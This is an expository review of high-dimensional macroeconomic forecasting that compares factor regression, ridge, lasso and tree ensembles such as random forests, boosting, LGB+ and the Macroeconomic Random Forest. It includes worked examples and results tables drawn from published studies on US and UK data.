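The ridge weight follows from the eigendecomposition X′X/T = VDV′, where the columns of V are the eigenvectors and D has the eigenvalues d_i on its diagonal. Adding νI to X′X adds ν/T to every eigenvalue and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The least-squares forecast is a sum over components in which each term is divided by d_i. Ridge divides the same term by d_i + ν/T, so it multiplies each least-squares term by the weight d_i/(d_i + ν/T). If there are more series than months, some eigenvalues are zero and their components drop out.

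Suppose a panel has three components, with eigenvalues of 50, 5 and 0.5, and ν/T is 5.

| Eigenvalue | Least squares | Regression on one factor | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Sum of squared weights | 3 | 1 | 1.08 |

*Weight on each component when the penalty divided by the number of months is 5.*

The last row determines the estimation variance. The components are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and each c_i has a sampling variance of σ²/T, where σ² is the noise variance. For months like those in the sample, estimation therefore adds σ²/T times the sum of squared weights to the expected squared error. Ridge uses all three components but adds only 8 per cent more variance than a regression on one factor, and about a third as much as least squares.

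Both methods introduce bias. Ridge removes half of what the second component contributes to the forecast, and the one-factor regression removes all of it. Let the component's signal be the variance it truly explains in the target, and let its noise be σ²/T. Keeping the component in full adds the noise to the expected squared forecast error, and dropping it adds the signal. Giving it a weight of one half adds a quarter of each, which is less than either alternative adds if the signal is between a third of the noise and three times the noise. A half-weight is therefore a good choice when the forecaster can't tell whether the component is worth including. Outside that range, a factor regression that correctly keeps or drops the component does better.

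*Envelope-Guided Regularization for Improved Prediction in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression* (2025) summarises the difference as thresholding in factor regression and shrinkage in ridge. *Double Descent* (2024) points out that ridge approximates a regression on principal components to the extent that every eigenvalue is clearly large or clearly small. Without the middle component in the example, the ridge weights would be 0.91 and 0.09, compared with 1 and 0 in factor regression. A panel with a strong factor structure has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, which is the main reason the two methods produce similar forecasts from macroeconomic data.

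Ridge also shares a weakness of factor regression. The weights it gives the components don't depend on the target, so if the target follows a component with a small eigenvalue, ridge shrinks that component's coefficient nearly to zero.

### Why lasso chooses series

Lasso has a simple rule when the predictors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Let c be the least-squares coefficient on a predictor. The lasso coefficient is

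- c − ν/(2T) if c is above ν/(2T),
- 0 if c is between −ν/(2T) and ν/(2T),
- c + ν/(2T) if c is below −ν/(2T).

Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. With a threshold of 0.10, least-squares coefficients of 0.40, 0.15 and −0.05 become 0.30, 0.05 and 0. Ridge would instead multiply all three by the same fraction. With ν/T = 0.5, they become 0.27, 0.10 and −0.03.

Principal components are uncorrelated, so a forecaster can rescale them and apply this rule directly, keeping the components most closely related to the target, whatever their eigenvalues. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues include such models among their alternatives to the standard factor regression. They note that the standard regression is not a special case of the elastic net, because it selects components in order of their eigenvalues.

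Ridge gives the same forecast whether it is applied to the original series or to their components, because rotating the series into components leaves the sum of squared coefficients unchanged. The rotation does change the sum of absolute values, so the lasso forecast differs between the two. Lasso sets coefficients to zero among whichever predictors the forecaster supplies, so applying it to the original series produces a short list of series.

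The penalties also explain why lasso selects few series when many carry the same information. Suppose the forecast needs a total coefficient of 0.4 on two nearly identical series. Ridge penalises the sum of squares, which is 0.08 if the series share the coefficient equally and 0.16 if one gets all of it, so ridge divides it between them. Lasso penalises the sum of absolute values, which is 0.4 either way, so a small difference in how well the two series fit the sample can decide which one gets most or all of the coefficient.

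If 130 series measure the same factor equally well, spreading a given total coefficient evenly over all of them reduces the ridge penalty to 1/130 of its value for a single series but leaves the lasso penalty unchanged. Averaging series improves the fit by cancelling noise, so lasso usually keeps more than one. But once the chosen series follow the factor fairly closely, another one would improve the fit by less than its penalty, so lasso gives it a coefficient of zero.

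Lasso's selection depends on the target, unlike the weights in ridge and factor regression. In principle, this lets it find a series that predicts the target well but is only weakly related to the rest of the panel. De Mol and colleagues expected lasso to have an advantage in such cases. They also thought a regression on a few observable series should, in principle, be easier to interpret.

### What happens as the panel grows

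If a few factors drive both a large panel and the target, no single series should have a large coefficient. In the earlier example, one factor accounts for a fifth of the variance of every series and the idiosyncratic components are independent. If the predictable part of the target equals the factor and the covariances are known exactly, the best coefficients are as follows.

| Number of series | Best coefficient on each | Sum of coefficients | Squared correlation of forecast with factor |
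|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.160 | 1.60 | 0.71 |
| 130 | 0.017 | 2.17 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 2.23 | 1.00 |

*Best linear forecast when every series measures one factor equally well.*

As the number of series n increases, each coefficient goes to zero but their sum does not, and the forecast approaches the one a forecaster would make if they could observe the factor. In *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, the working-paper version of their article, De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2006) prove this for several factors and weakly correlated idiosyncratic components. The square root of the sum of squared coefficients shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the gap between the best forecast from all the series and the forecast from the true factors.

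The true model in this case is dense. This is close to what the ridge prior assumes, and it means that the penalty must rise with the size of the panel. In their 2008 article, De Mol and colleagues show that the ridge forecast converges to the factor forecast if the penalty grows in proportion to n and, as the sample lengthens, faster than √T but more slowly than T. As the panel and the sample grow, ν/T becomes negligible beside the eigenvalues of the factors, so the weights on the factors approach 1, while the weights on the other components approach 0. The result holds however large the panel is relative to the sample. They leave the corresponding theory for lasso to future work.

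Chi and colleagues describe this result as an asymptotic equivalence between ridge and factor models when predictors are strongly correlated. The 2008 proof gave ridge a slower rate of convergence than the known rate for principal components, but Boot and Keijsers show that this gap came from the method of proof. If the factors are strong, the errors of both forecasts shrink at the same rate, set by the smaller of √n and √T. If the factors are weak, both methods still converge under the same conditions, but ridge can converge more slowly when the panel is large relative to the sample. A weak factor has a smaller eigenvalue, so preserving it requires a lighter penalty, which lets in more noise from the other components.

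Their simulations show a case in which ridge does better. They generated panels with two factors and between 100 and 500 series and months, set the number of components in the factor regression to the true number of factors, and used the best penalty in hindsight for ridge. When the idiosyncratic components were independent over time, the factor regression was always more accurate. When these components had a month-to-month correlation of 0.7 and the factors were weak, the factor regression became much less accurate in small samples, while ridge's accuracy hardly changed. Persistent noise can produce a component with a larger eigenvalue than a factor. A regression on exactly two components may then include the noise and drop the factor, whereas ridge gives similar weights to components with similar eigenvalues. Allowing the factor regression to use more components recovered most of the lost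 accuracy.

Boot and Keijsers also varied the length of the estimation window for 127 series from FRED-MD. Factor regression beat ridge for about 10 per cent of the series when the window had slightly more months than predictors, and for nearly 40 per cent when it had a third as many months as predictors. Factor regression's relative improvement in shorter windows agrees with the theory. However, ridge won more often at every window length, which does not follow from the convergence rates and is closer to the results of the simulations with persistent noise.

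### The test on US data

De Mol and colleagues compared the three methods on 131 monthly US series from January 1959 to December 2003. For each month from 1970, they estimated every model on the previous ten years and forecast twelve months ahead. The targets were growth in industrial production and the change in annual consumer price inflation. The benchmark forecasts were average growth for production and no change in inflation for prices. The models used only current values of the series, since adding the target's own past did not make the forecasts significantly more accurate.

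They tried between 1 and 75 principal components. For lasso, they adjusted the penalty every month to keep a fixed number of series, also between 1 and 75. For ridge, they chose nine penalties that left between 10 and 90 per cent of the target's variance unexplained in the first sample, and kept each one fixed from then on.

| Target and method | 1971–2002 | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 | Variance of forecasts |
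|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, 10 components | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Production, ridge | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.08 | 0.49 |
| Production, lasso with 10 series | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| Prices, 3 components | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.55 |
| Prices, ridge | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.11 | 0.24 |
| Prices, lasso with 10 series | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.26 |

*Mean squared error relative to the benchmark, from De Mol and colleagues. The last column is the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the target. The ridge penalty is 141 for production and 528 for prices.*

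These are the best settings over the whole period, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have known, but accuracy was not very sensitive to the choice. For production, the relative error of ridge stayed between 0.56 and 0.64 with penalties from 64 to 1,141. Lasso stayed between 0.60 and 0.64 with 5 to 25 series, and factor regression between 0.54 and 0.65 with 3 to 25 components. Using 75 components raised the error to 1.56 because estimation variance outweighed the signal.

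All of the gain came before 1985. Afterwards, every method in the table did worse than its benchmark. Much heavier ridge penalties reduced the relative error after 1985 to 0.98 for production and 0.95 for prices, but did so by moving the forecast close to the benchmark. The three methods also failed at the same time, which suggests that they were using the same information and that it had stopped being useful.

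The correlations between the forecasts support this. For production, the forecast from ten components had a correlation of 0.92 with the ridge forecast in the table and 0.85 with the lasso forecast. Any two forecasts that follow the same outcome will be correlated to some extent, but the errors and variances in the table imply a correlation of only about 0.5 from that alone. The correlations were also highest around the settings that forecast best. With a single series, the lasso forecast had a correlation of only 0.05 with the factor forecast and a relative error of 0.86. For prices, the ridge forecast in the table had a correlation of 0.92 with the factor forecast. The accepted manuscript gives the same seven lasso correlations for prices as for production, which looks like a copying error, so only the production figures are usable for lasso.

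Highly correlated forecasts can still differ in size. For production, the ridge forecasts rose and fell with the factor forecasts but had about half their variance, so they moved about 30 per cent less. A policymaker using either model would reach the same view about whether growth was likely to strengthen or weaken, but would expect a smaller change when using ridge.

The best ridge forecast was in effect a factor forecast with a gradual cut-off, which helps to explain the agreement. A ten-year window has 108 months with a known outcome twelve months later, so a penalty of 141 makes ν/T about 1.3. The eigenvalues of 131 standardised series sum to 131. A component that explains 10 per cent of the panel's variance therefore gets a weight of 0.91, one that explains 1 per cent gets 0.50, and one that explains 0.1 per cent gets 0.09.

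Lasso's agreement with the factor forecast is more surprising, because lasso used only about ten series. De Mol and colleagues attribute the agreement to collinearity, which allows a few well-chosen series to stand in for the common factors. In the one-factor example, the series need not even be well chosen, since the best forecast from any ten has a correlation of 0.86 with the best forecast from all 130. Real panels have several factors and series of uneven quality, so this figure is only an illustration, but it suggests that lasso can forecast well without finding the series that matter.

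### Which series lasso selected

If many short lists of predictors forecast about equally well, small changes in the data can replace one list with another. De Mol and colleagues compared the series lasso selected in January 1970 and December 2001, with the penalty set to keep about ten. The two lists for industrial production had no series in common, and those for consumer prices shared only building permits in the Midwest. Two random draws of ten series from 131 would share 0.8 on average, so the overlap was no greater than expected by chance.

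Lasso selected some variables that a macroeconomist might choose, such as commodity prices, interest-rate spreads, money and the stock market. It also selected narrower series, including employment in mining, employment in wholesale trade and the price of medical care at the end of the sample. Lasso may have selected these series because they fitted slightly better than their near-duplicates over one decade, not because mining or medical care is especially important to the economy.

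Collinearity could explain the turnover, since it would make the list unstable even if the economy never changed. The economy may also have changed over the 32 years, so that different series became useful. De Mol and colleagues consider both explanations plausible, and the comparison can't separate them because the two estimation windows share no months. To isolate collinearity, one would have to make small changes to the data within one window and see whether the list changed. Giannone and colleagues later examined the broader question of whether the data support a short list at all, using a spike-and-slab prior, under which the number of series is estimated from the data.

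The 2008 article drops the counts of shared series and adds that the selected variables "generally belong to the same economic category". If so, lasso selected categories more consistently than individual series. This weakens Wang and colleagues' case for using variable selection to identify which predictors influence the target. A forecaster could reasonably report that housing data entered the forecast, but would have much weaker grounds for singling out permits in the Midwest. De Mol and colleagues conclude that, with data this collinear, lasso is unlikely to be easier to interpret economically than principal components or ridge.

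## How tree ensembles select and average

Ridge and lasso forecast from a weighted sum of the series. A regression tree instead sorts past months into groups with similar economic conditions, then forecasts the average outcome of the group that matches the current month. Forecasters usually combine hundreds of trees, either by averaging their forecasts (a random forest) or by adding them up (boosting).

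### A single tree

To grow a tree that forecasts industrial production, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Take one series and one threshold, such as housing starts below a certain level, and divide the past months into two groups.
2. Compute the average of later production growth in each group, and add up the squared differences from those averages.
3. Try every series and every threshold, and keep the split with the smallest sum.
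4. Repeat within each group until the groups are small, for example about five months each.

With 122 series and 600 months, there are about 73,000 candidates for the first split. The algorithm is greedy: it takes the best split available at each stage and never checks whether a different first split would have led to a better tree. Splits depend only on the order of a series' values, so taking its logarithm or standardising it doesn't affect them, but differencing it does because that changes how its values rank the months.

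A deep tree has little bias because it can follow almost any pattern, but its variance is high. If the final group has five months with independent outcomes, averaging them adds a fifth of the noise variance to the expected squared error, even if the forecaster fixed the groups in advance. The actual increase is larger because a search over thousands of splits also finds some that fit only noise. Collinearity raises the variance further. Total industrial production and manufacturing production may give almost the same first split, so a few months of data can decide which one the algorithm picks, and every later split depends on that choice. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues say that predictions from single trees usually have high variance.

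### Averaging many trees

A random forest averages trees that differ because of deliberate randomness:

1. Draw months at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. This is a bootstrap sample, and it leaves out about 37 per cent of the months.
2. Grow a deep tree on it, but at each split consider only a random subset of the series, typically a third.
3. Repeat, for example 500 times, and average the forecasts.

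Suppose each tree's forecast has variance s² and any two have correlation r. The variance of the average of B trees is the sum of B variances and B(B − 1) covariances, divided by B²:

variance of the forest = [B·s² + B(B − 1)·r·s²]/B² = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/B

| Correlation between trees | 10 trees | 100 trees | 500 trees | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.820 | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.5 |
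| 0.2 | 0.280 | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.2 |

*Variance of the average forecast, as a multiple of the variance of one tree.*

Beyond the first hundred trees, adding more barely reduces the variance, whereas lowering the correlation between trees from 0.5 to 0.2 removes more than half of what remains. The correlation can't fall to zero because, as *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) points out, all the trees average outcomes from the same dataset. Extra trees average away only the randomness that the forecaster added, and the remaining variance, r·s², comes from having a single history.

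Bootstrapping lowers the correlation between trees, r, because any two trees have only about 40 per cent of the original months in common. Random subsets of series lower it further by making trees split on different variables. *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024) finds that trees are less correlated when they share fewer splits. But *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) points out that restricting the choice of series also changes the variance of each tree, s². If the restriction raised s² by 20 per cent and lowered r from 0.5 to 0.3, the variance of a large forest would fall from 0.50 to 0.36 times the original variance of a single tree. In that paper's simulations, the restriction always reduced the forest's variance overall.

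Averaging trees doesn't change their bias, so forests use deep trees, which have low bias and high variance. Breiman, who introduced the method in *Random Forests*, expresses the same trade-off in terms of the strength of the individual trees and the correlation between them.

### Boosting

Boosting, by contrast, starts from shallow trees, which are stable but too simple. The first forecast is the historical average. The algorithm fits a small tree to the errors, adds a fraction of that tree's predictions (the learning rate, often 0.1 or less) to the forecast, then fits another tree to the new errors. Each tree depends on the ones before it, so the formula for averages doesn't apply. Additional trees reduce bias but eventually increase variance as they start to fit noise.

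The learning rate and the number of steps together act as a penalty. Suppose one pattern explains part of the target and each tree estimates exactly what is left of it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast includes 65 per cent of the pattern after 10 trees and 99.5 per cent after 50, so stopping at 10 shrinks the pattern by about a third. Weaker patterns, which fewer trees pick up, shrink more. Forecasters usually stop when the error on held-out data no longer falls, and a small learning rate lets them choose the stopping point more finely.

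### Selection within trees, averaging across them

A tree selects strictly, because a series it never splits on has no effect on its forecast. A boosted tree with three levels of splits can use at most seven series, but an ensemble of trees can use nearly all the available series. A deep tree that divides 600 months into groups of five makes about 119 splits, so 500 such trees make about 60,000. With 122 series, that is an average of nearly 500 splits per series.

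Random forests spread their splits across near-duplicate series because each split considers only a random subset of the series. If that subset is a third of them, it contains exactly one of a given pair four times as often as it contains both, so both series get used even if one fits slightly better. With ten near-duplicates, at least one is available at 98 per cent of splits, so the forest can almost always use the information they share. Lasso would tend to keep one or two of the ten and drop the rest.

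In *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) compare the averaging of trees in a forest with ridge. Some trees use a given series and others do not, so averaging shrinks its influence towards zero without eliminating it. The amount of shrinkage depends on how many randomly chosen series the forest considers at each split. If only one series matters, a forest that considers a third of them can't use it at two-thirds of the splits. In *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, Goulet Coulombe (2020) notes that considering a large enough share lets a forest discard useless predictors, but also makes the trees more alike. A forest can therefore be closer to sparse or to dense, depending on a setting that forecasters often leave at its default.

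### Factors as inputs

Trees make poor use of a factor that is measured only through many noisy series. In the earlier example, one factor accounts for a fifth of the variance of every series. If the predictable part of the target equals that factor and the data are normally distributed, splitting the months at the median of one series captures only 13 per cent of the predictable variance. Splitting at the median of a factor estimated from 130 series captures 62 per cent. Without the estimated factor, a tree would need many splits to average out the noise in individual series, and each split leaves fewer months for the next.

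Forecasters can give the trees factors alone or alongside the original series. When a tree picks an estimated factor, it uses the series weights computed by principal components instead of building its own combination. Goulet Coulombe argues that forecasters who include both factors and series don't need to decide in advance between a sparse and a dense model.

*Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* tests these choices on ten monthly US variables, at six horizons from one month to two years, with forecasts from 1980 to 2017. It compares 16 combinations of inputs in random forests, boosted trees and three linear methods. These included the usual growth rates, factors, untransformed levels and two summaries of each series' recent past. One summary consists of averages over the latest month, the latest two months, the latest three and so on. The other, moving-average factors, consists of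 principal components of a single series' lags. Both reduce the number of splits a tree needs, since it can split on a three-month average directly instead of on each month in turn.

Factors appeared in most of the best combinations. For consumer and producer prices, a random forest with factors as its only inputs was best at most horizons. But the best models for industrial production three to twelve months ahead used moving averages and no factors. The best models for employment, unemployment and income at horizons up to a year also all used moving averages. Adding them to a forest's inputs improved accuracy by up to 16 per cent of the target's variance for industrial production and 14 per cent for employment.

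The lists of winning models should be read with some caution, because each winner was picked from well over a hundred alternatives after the outcomes were known. The average effects are more reliable. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that, across methods, replacing the full set of original series with a few factors made forecasts substantially more accurate, especially with trees and at longer horizons. This suggests that factors can still help even when a method can handle a large panel.

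The study also varied how it built the forecast. A forecaster can predict average growth over the next year directly, or predict each month's growth separately and average the results. With least squares, the two give the same answer. With trees or penalties they differ, because the model can select different series for each month. If each of the twelve months depends on its own 25 predictors, a direct forecast depends on all 300, which is much harder to learn. Separate forecasts were better for most measures of activity, with gains of up to about 30 per cent. Direct forecasts were better for prices and money at horizons of six to twelve months, where much the same predictors mattered in every month.

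### Trees that change the coefficients of a linear model

A tree splits observations into groups and predicts one value for each, so it approximates a straight-line relationship with a series of steps. With a normally distributed predictor, two groups capture 64 per cent of the variance from a linear effect, four capture 88 per cent and eight capture about 97 per cent. A linear regression captures all of it with one coefficient. This matters in macroeconomics because samples are short and a variable's own recent growth is often its best predictor.

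The Macroeconomic Random Forest puts a small regression in each group instead of an average. For unemployment, Goulet Coulombe uses

y(t+h) = a(t) + b₁(t)·y(t) + b₂(t)·y(t−1) + c₁(t)·F₁(t) + c₂(t)·F₂(t) + e(t+h)

where y is the change in unemployment and F₁ and F₂ are two factors. The five coefficients vary over time because they depend on economic conditions, and the trees determine how. At each split, the algorithm estimates this regression separately for the two groups of months and chooses the split that gives the smallest total error, with a light ridge penalty. It also gives some weight to neighbouring periods, so that the coefficients change fairly smoothly, and it resamples the data in blocks, since adjacent observations are too alike to treat as independent. Averaging over the trees gives one set of coefficients for each date. An ordinary forest is the special case with only the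 intercept a(t).

Goulet Coulombe tested the method on quarterly US data from 2003 to 2014, using the 248 series in FRED-QD. For unemployment, its root mean squared error was 25 to 30 per cent lower than that of a four-lag autoregression. Part of this gain came from better inputs, since adding moving-average factors to an ordinary forest reduced its error by about 15 per cent. The linear part and the other changes removed another 10 to 15 per cent. Much of the gain probably comes from 2008, when the model predicted the sharp rise in unemployment one quarter ahead and the autoregression followed only with a delay.

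The coefficients help explain the result. The second factor mostly reflects forward-looking series such as interest-rate spreads and building permits, and its coefficient nearly doubled around recessions. A regression with fixed coefficients had to use a single value between those for calm and turbulent periods.

The forecaster still has to choose the linear part, and a poor choice removes the method's advantage over an ordinary forest. In simulations where the linear part contained only irrelevant variables, the method did about as well as an ordinary forest. In the quarterly test, an ordinary forest with moving-average factors forecast inflation best. Inflation depended little on its own past in those years, so adding autoregressive terms helped little.

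### Boosting with linear steps

*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) modifies LightGBM, a standard boosting program, to choose the linear part during fitting rather than in advance. At each step, it draws a random sample of the observations and fits two candidates to the current errors: a shallow tree, and a regression on the single series most correlated with those errors. It compares the two on the observations left out of the sample and adds a fraction of the better one to the forecast. A simpler version follows a fixed schedule, with one linear step after every block of trees, usually 5 to 20 trees per block.

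The linear steps connect LGB+ to lasso, because repeatedly adjusting the coefficient on the most correlated series by a small amount produces approximately the lasso solution. Stopping earlier corresponds to a larger penalty. LGB+ can therefore fit a linear equation with a short list of series while its trees capture thresholds and interactions. In Goulet Coulombe's test, the inputs also include four factors and moving averages of each series.

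| Target and quarters ahead | Period | Random forest | Boosted trees | LGB+ | LGB+ on a fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 | 2007–2019 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Unemployment, 2 | 2007–2019 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Industrial production, 1 | 2007–2019 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| GDP, 2 | 2007–2019 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Inflation, 1 | 2007–2019 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
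| Unemployment, 1 | 2022–2025 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Industrial production, 1 | 2022–2025 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 1.69 |
| Inflation, 1 | 2021–2025 | 1.18 | 1.58 | 1.03 | 1.14 |

*Root mean squared error relative to a four-lag autoregression, from Goulet Coulombe's paper on LGB+. The later periods end in the first quarter of 2025.*

The linear steps helped most with unemployment before the pandemic. They didn't help with GDP two quarters ahead. The two versions sometimes differ a lot. The later periods contain only 13 to 17 quarters, so a few large errors can determine the results in those rows.

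The benefit is clearer in simulations. With 250 observations, a purely linear relationship and equal amounts of signal and noise, least squares explained 49 per cent of the variance in new data, a random forest 42 per cent, ordinary boosting 40 per cent, and the two versions of LGB+ 43 and 45 per cent. When the relationship was a rapidly oscillating curve, the forest did best, explaining 19 per cent against 14 and 13 per cent for the two versions of LGB+. These simulations have only six predictors, so they provide little evidence about choosing among a hundred collinear series.

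The forecast is the sum of the linear steps and the trees, so a forecaster can report how much each contributed. Crediting individual series is a broader question, for which forecasters often use Shapley values. Before the pandemic, the lags of industrial production affected its forecast almost entirely through the linear part. After 2021, the linear part made those forecasts worse. Output of nondurable materials, which had usually fallen before recessions, signalled a recession after interest rates rose in 2022, but none followed.

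### Forecasts beyond past experience

A tree's forecast is an average of past outcomes, as is a forest's, so neither can go above the highest outcome in the sample or below the lowest. Boosted trees have a similar limitation in practice, because each step adds averages of past errors. A linear model has no such limit, so its forecast can fall to a new low if orders fall twice as far as ever before.

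Ordinary tree ensembles' inability to extrapolate mattered during the pandemic. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) forecasts UK hours worked one month ahead during the first nine months of 2020. Four versions of the Macroeconomic Random Forest had mean squared errors 0.69 to 0.78 times that of an autoregression. For the other nonlinear methods, including ordinary forests and boosted trees, the ratio was between 1.05 and 1.5. Purely linear models with many predictors did even worse, so the ability to extrapolate wasn't enough on its own.

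It could also do harm. The UK sample began in 1998, and its only earlier recession came with a fall in house prices. Linear models that used the whole panel therefore predicted a housing slump in 2020, and their mean squared errors for the housing component of retail prices were more than ten times the autoregression's. The linear model that had forecast employment best before the pandemic predicted a collapse, but government support kept employment fairly stable. A forest offers some protection against such errors because it cannot predict values outside the range in its training data.

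The inability of forests to extrapolate does not seem to explain why machine-learning models underpredicted US inflation in 2021. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) used data up to December 2020 to forecast consumer price inflation for each month of 2021. Inflation averaged 6.93 per cent at an annual rate, but the average forecast from five machine-learning models was 3.00 per cent, below the 3.52 per cent from a simple model based only on past inflation. One of the five was a random forest, but three were ridge, lasso and the elastic net, which can extrapolate. The sample also went back to 1960, so it included the 1970s, when inflation was often higher than in 2021. A forest could have forecast 7 per cent if it had grouped December 2020 with months from that decade.

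Stevanović attributes the failure to the sample, in which decades of low inflation outweighed the 1970s. Estimating the simple model on 1973–1980 alone raised its forecast to 6.19 per cent. Choosing that period required judging that the 1970s were the right comparison, which is easier in hindsight, although oil prices and supply-chain pressures were already rising in December 2020. The machine-learning models began to raise their near-term forecasts in May 2021 but still predicted that inflation would soon fall back.

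The limit would have mattered more in a shorter sample. In the UK, annual inflation stayed below 6 per cent from 1998 until 2022, when it passed 11 per cent, so a forest trained only on those years could not have forecast the peak. A forecaster can partly avoid this by predicting the change in inflation instead of its level. The limit then applies to the size of the change, so the forecast can reach a new high if inflation is already rising.

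## Which approach forecasts better

Factor models and regularised regressions usually differ by only a few per cent in accuracy when tested on the same data. Changing the target, the horizon or the test period often matters more than changing the method. Nonlinear methods such as tree ensembles have sometimes done clearly better than both, but studies disagree about when.

### Whether the smaller components help

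De Mol and colleagues found little difference between factor regression, ridge and lasso, but they forecast only two target variables. In *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, Stock and Watson (2012) used 143 targets to examine whether a forecaster who keeps the first five principal components loses accuracy by ignoring the rest.

They compared this five-factor model with methods that can use many more components. These methods weight each component by its t-statistic, which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error:

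- Pretesting keeps a component if its t-statistic exceeds a threshold and drops it otherwise.
- Bagging runs the same pretest on many bootstrap samples and averages the results. A component near the threshold passes in some samples and fails in others, so it gets partial weight.
- Bayesian model averaging starts with a prior probability that each component matters and updates it from the data. The lower the updated probability, the more it shrinks the coefficient.

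Stock and Watson prove that, in large samples, all three forecasts have the form

forecast = ψ(t₁)c₁f₁ + ψ(t₂)c₂f₂ + … + ψ(t_n)c_n f_n

where f_i is a component with variance 1, c_i is its least-squares coefficient, t_i is its t-statistic, and the function ψ gives a weight between 0 and 1. Ridge has the same form, but its weights depend on how much of the panel's variance a component explains. Here they depend on how well the component predicts the target, so a small component can get a large weight if it is useful.

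| t-statistic | Pretesting | Bagging | Model averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

*Share of the least-squares coefficient that each method keeps, calculated from Stock and Watson's formulas. Pretesting and bagging use a threshold of 1.96. Model averaging gives each component an even chance of mattering and assumes that the true t-statistics of those that matter have a variance of 10.*

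The quarterly data run from 1960 to 2008. For each forecast from 1985 onwards, Stock and Watson used the latest 100 quarters, with 50 components and four lags of the target. They chose settings such as the pretest threshold by cross-validation, leaving a gap around each held-out quarter.

None of the alternatives beat the five-factor model for the typical series. One quarter ahead, the median root mean squared error relative to that model was 1.014 for model averaging, 1.022 for bagging and 1.048 for pretesting. Least squares on all 50 components had a median of 1.110. The medians for the three shrinkage methods were also above 1 at two and four quarters.

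| Type of series | Autoregression, 1 quarter | Autoregression, 4 quarters | Model averaging, 1 quarter | Model averaging, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP components | 1.029 | 0.981 | 1.032 | 1.033 |
| Industrial production | 1.028 | 0.953 | 1.031 | 1.008 |
| Employment | 1.022 | 0.978 | 1.033 | 1.022 |
| Unemployment rates | 1.138 | 1.218 | 0.995 | 1.056 |
| Housing | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.992 |
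| Inventories and orders | 1.020 | 0.932 | 0.920 | 1.021 |
| Prices | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.010 | 0.991 |
| All series | 1.007 | 0.980 | 1.014 | 1.014 |

*Median root mean squared error relative to the five-factor model, 1985–2008, from Stock and Watson. Values below 1 mean that the method in the column forecast better than the factor model.*

The autoregression, which ignores the panel, is hard to beat. The factor model beat it for 85 of the 143 series at one quarter, but for only 53 at four quarters. Unemployment is the clear exception, with the factor model's error about 12 per cent lower at one quarter and 18 per cent lower at four. Model averaging forecast inventories and orders well one quarter ahead, but this advantage was gone by four quarters.

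The weights help explain why shrinkage gained so little. For total employment, all the methods gave substantial weight only to components with t-statistics above about 3.2, and nearly all of these were among the first few components. In effect, the methods reproduced the factor model with some added estimation error. For the S&P 500 stock index, most methods put a weight of 0.1 to 0.2 on most of the components, as one would expect if no component predicts much.

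This test may be slightly unfair to the shrinkage methods, because Stock and Watson had to choose the methods' settings from only 100 quarters of data. They therefore also scored the methods by cross-validation over the whole sample, which is too generous because it uses the same data to choose and evaluate the settings. The median relative errors in this second test were slightly below 1, and Stock and Watson conclude that the true ratio is close to 1 for a typical series.

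All these methods are linear and start from principal components, so the comparison doesn't directly test lasso or ridge on the original series. It does show that five components contain most of the information in this panel that a linear model can use, at least for real activity. Stock and Watson expected any further improvement to come from nonlinear models or from coefficients that change over time.

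### Whether nonlinear models do better

Medeiros and co-authors (2021) used the FRED-MD dataset to forecast US inflation from 1990 to 2015, up to a year ahead. Random forests did best, ahead of lasso, ridge, factor models and simple benchmarks. Medeiros and co-authors attributed this to both the way forests select variables and nonlinear links between inflation and past economic conditions.

Comparing the accuracy of whole methods doesn't show which part of a method helps. A random forest, for example, differs from a factor regression in its functional form, how it controls variance and how it is tuned. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe et al., 2022) separates these features by comparing models that differ in one feature at a time, such as a linear and a nonlinear regression on the same factors. It then estimates the average effect of each feature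 across targets, horizons and dates.

Nonlinearity had the largest effect. It improved forecasts of industrial production, unemployment and the gap between long and short interest rates, especially at longer horizons and when combined with factors, but it made forecasts of inflation and housing starts worse. The gains came mainly when economic uncertainty or financial stress was high.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that ridge, lasso and the elastic net did not improve on the standard factor model. They concluded that factors remain the best form of regularisation for this kind of data. A forecaster who accepts this conclusion would first compress the panel into factors, then look for nonlinearity in how the factors relate to the target.

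Their result for inflation conflicts with that of Medeiros and co-authors, although both used FRED-MD. The details of the model probably matter, since a random forest using only factors forecast consumer prices best in Goulet Coulombe and colleagues' later work on data transformations. Nonlinear methods behave quite differently from one another, so one can work well even if they don't help on average.

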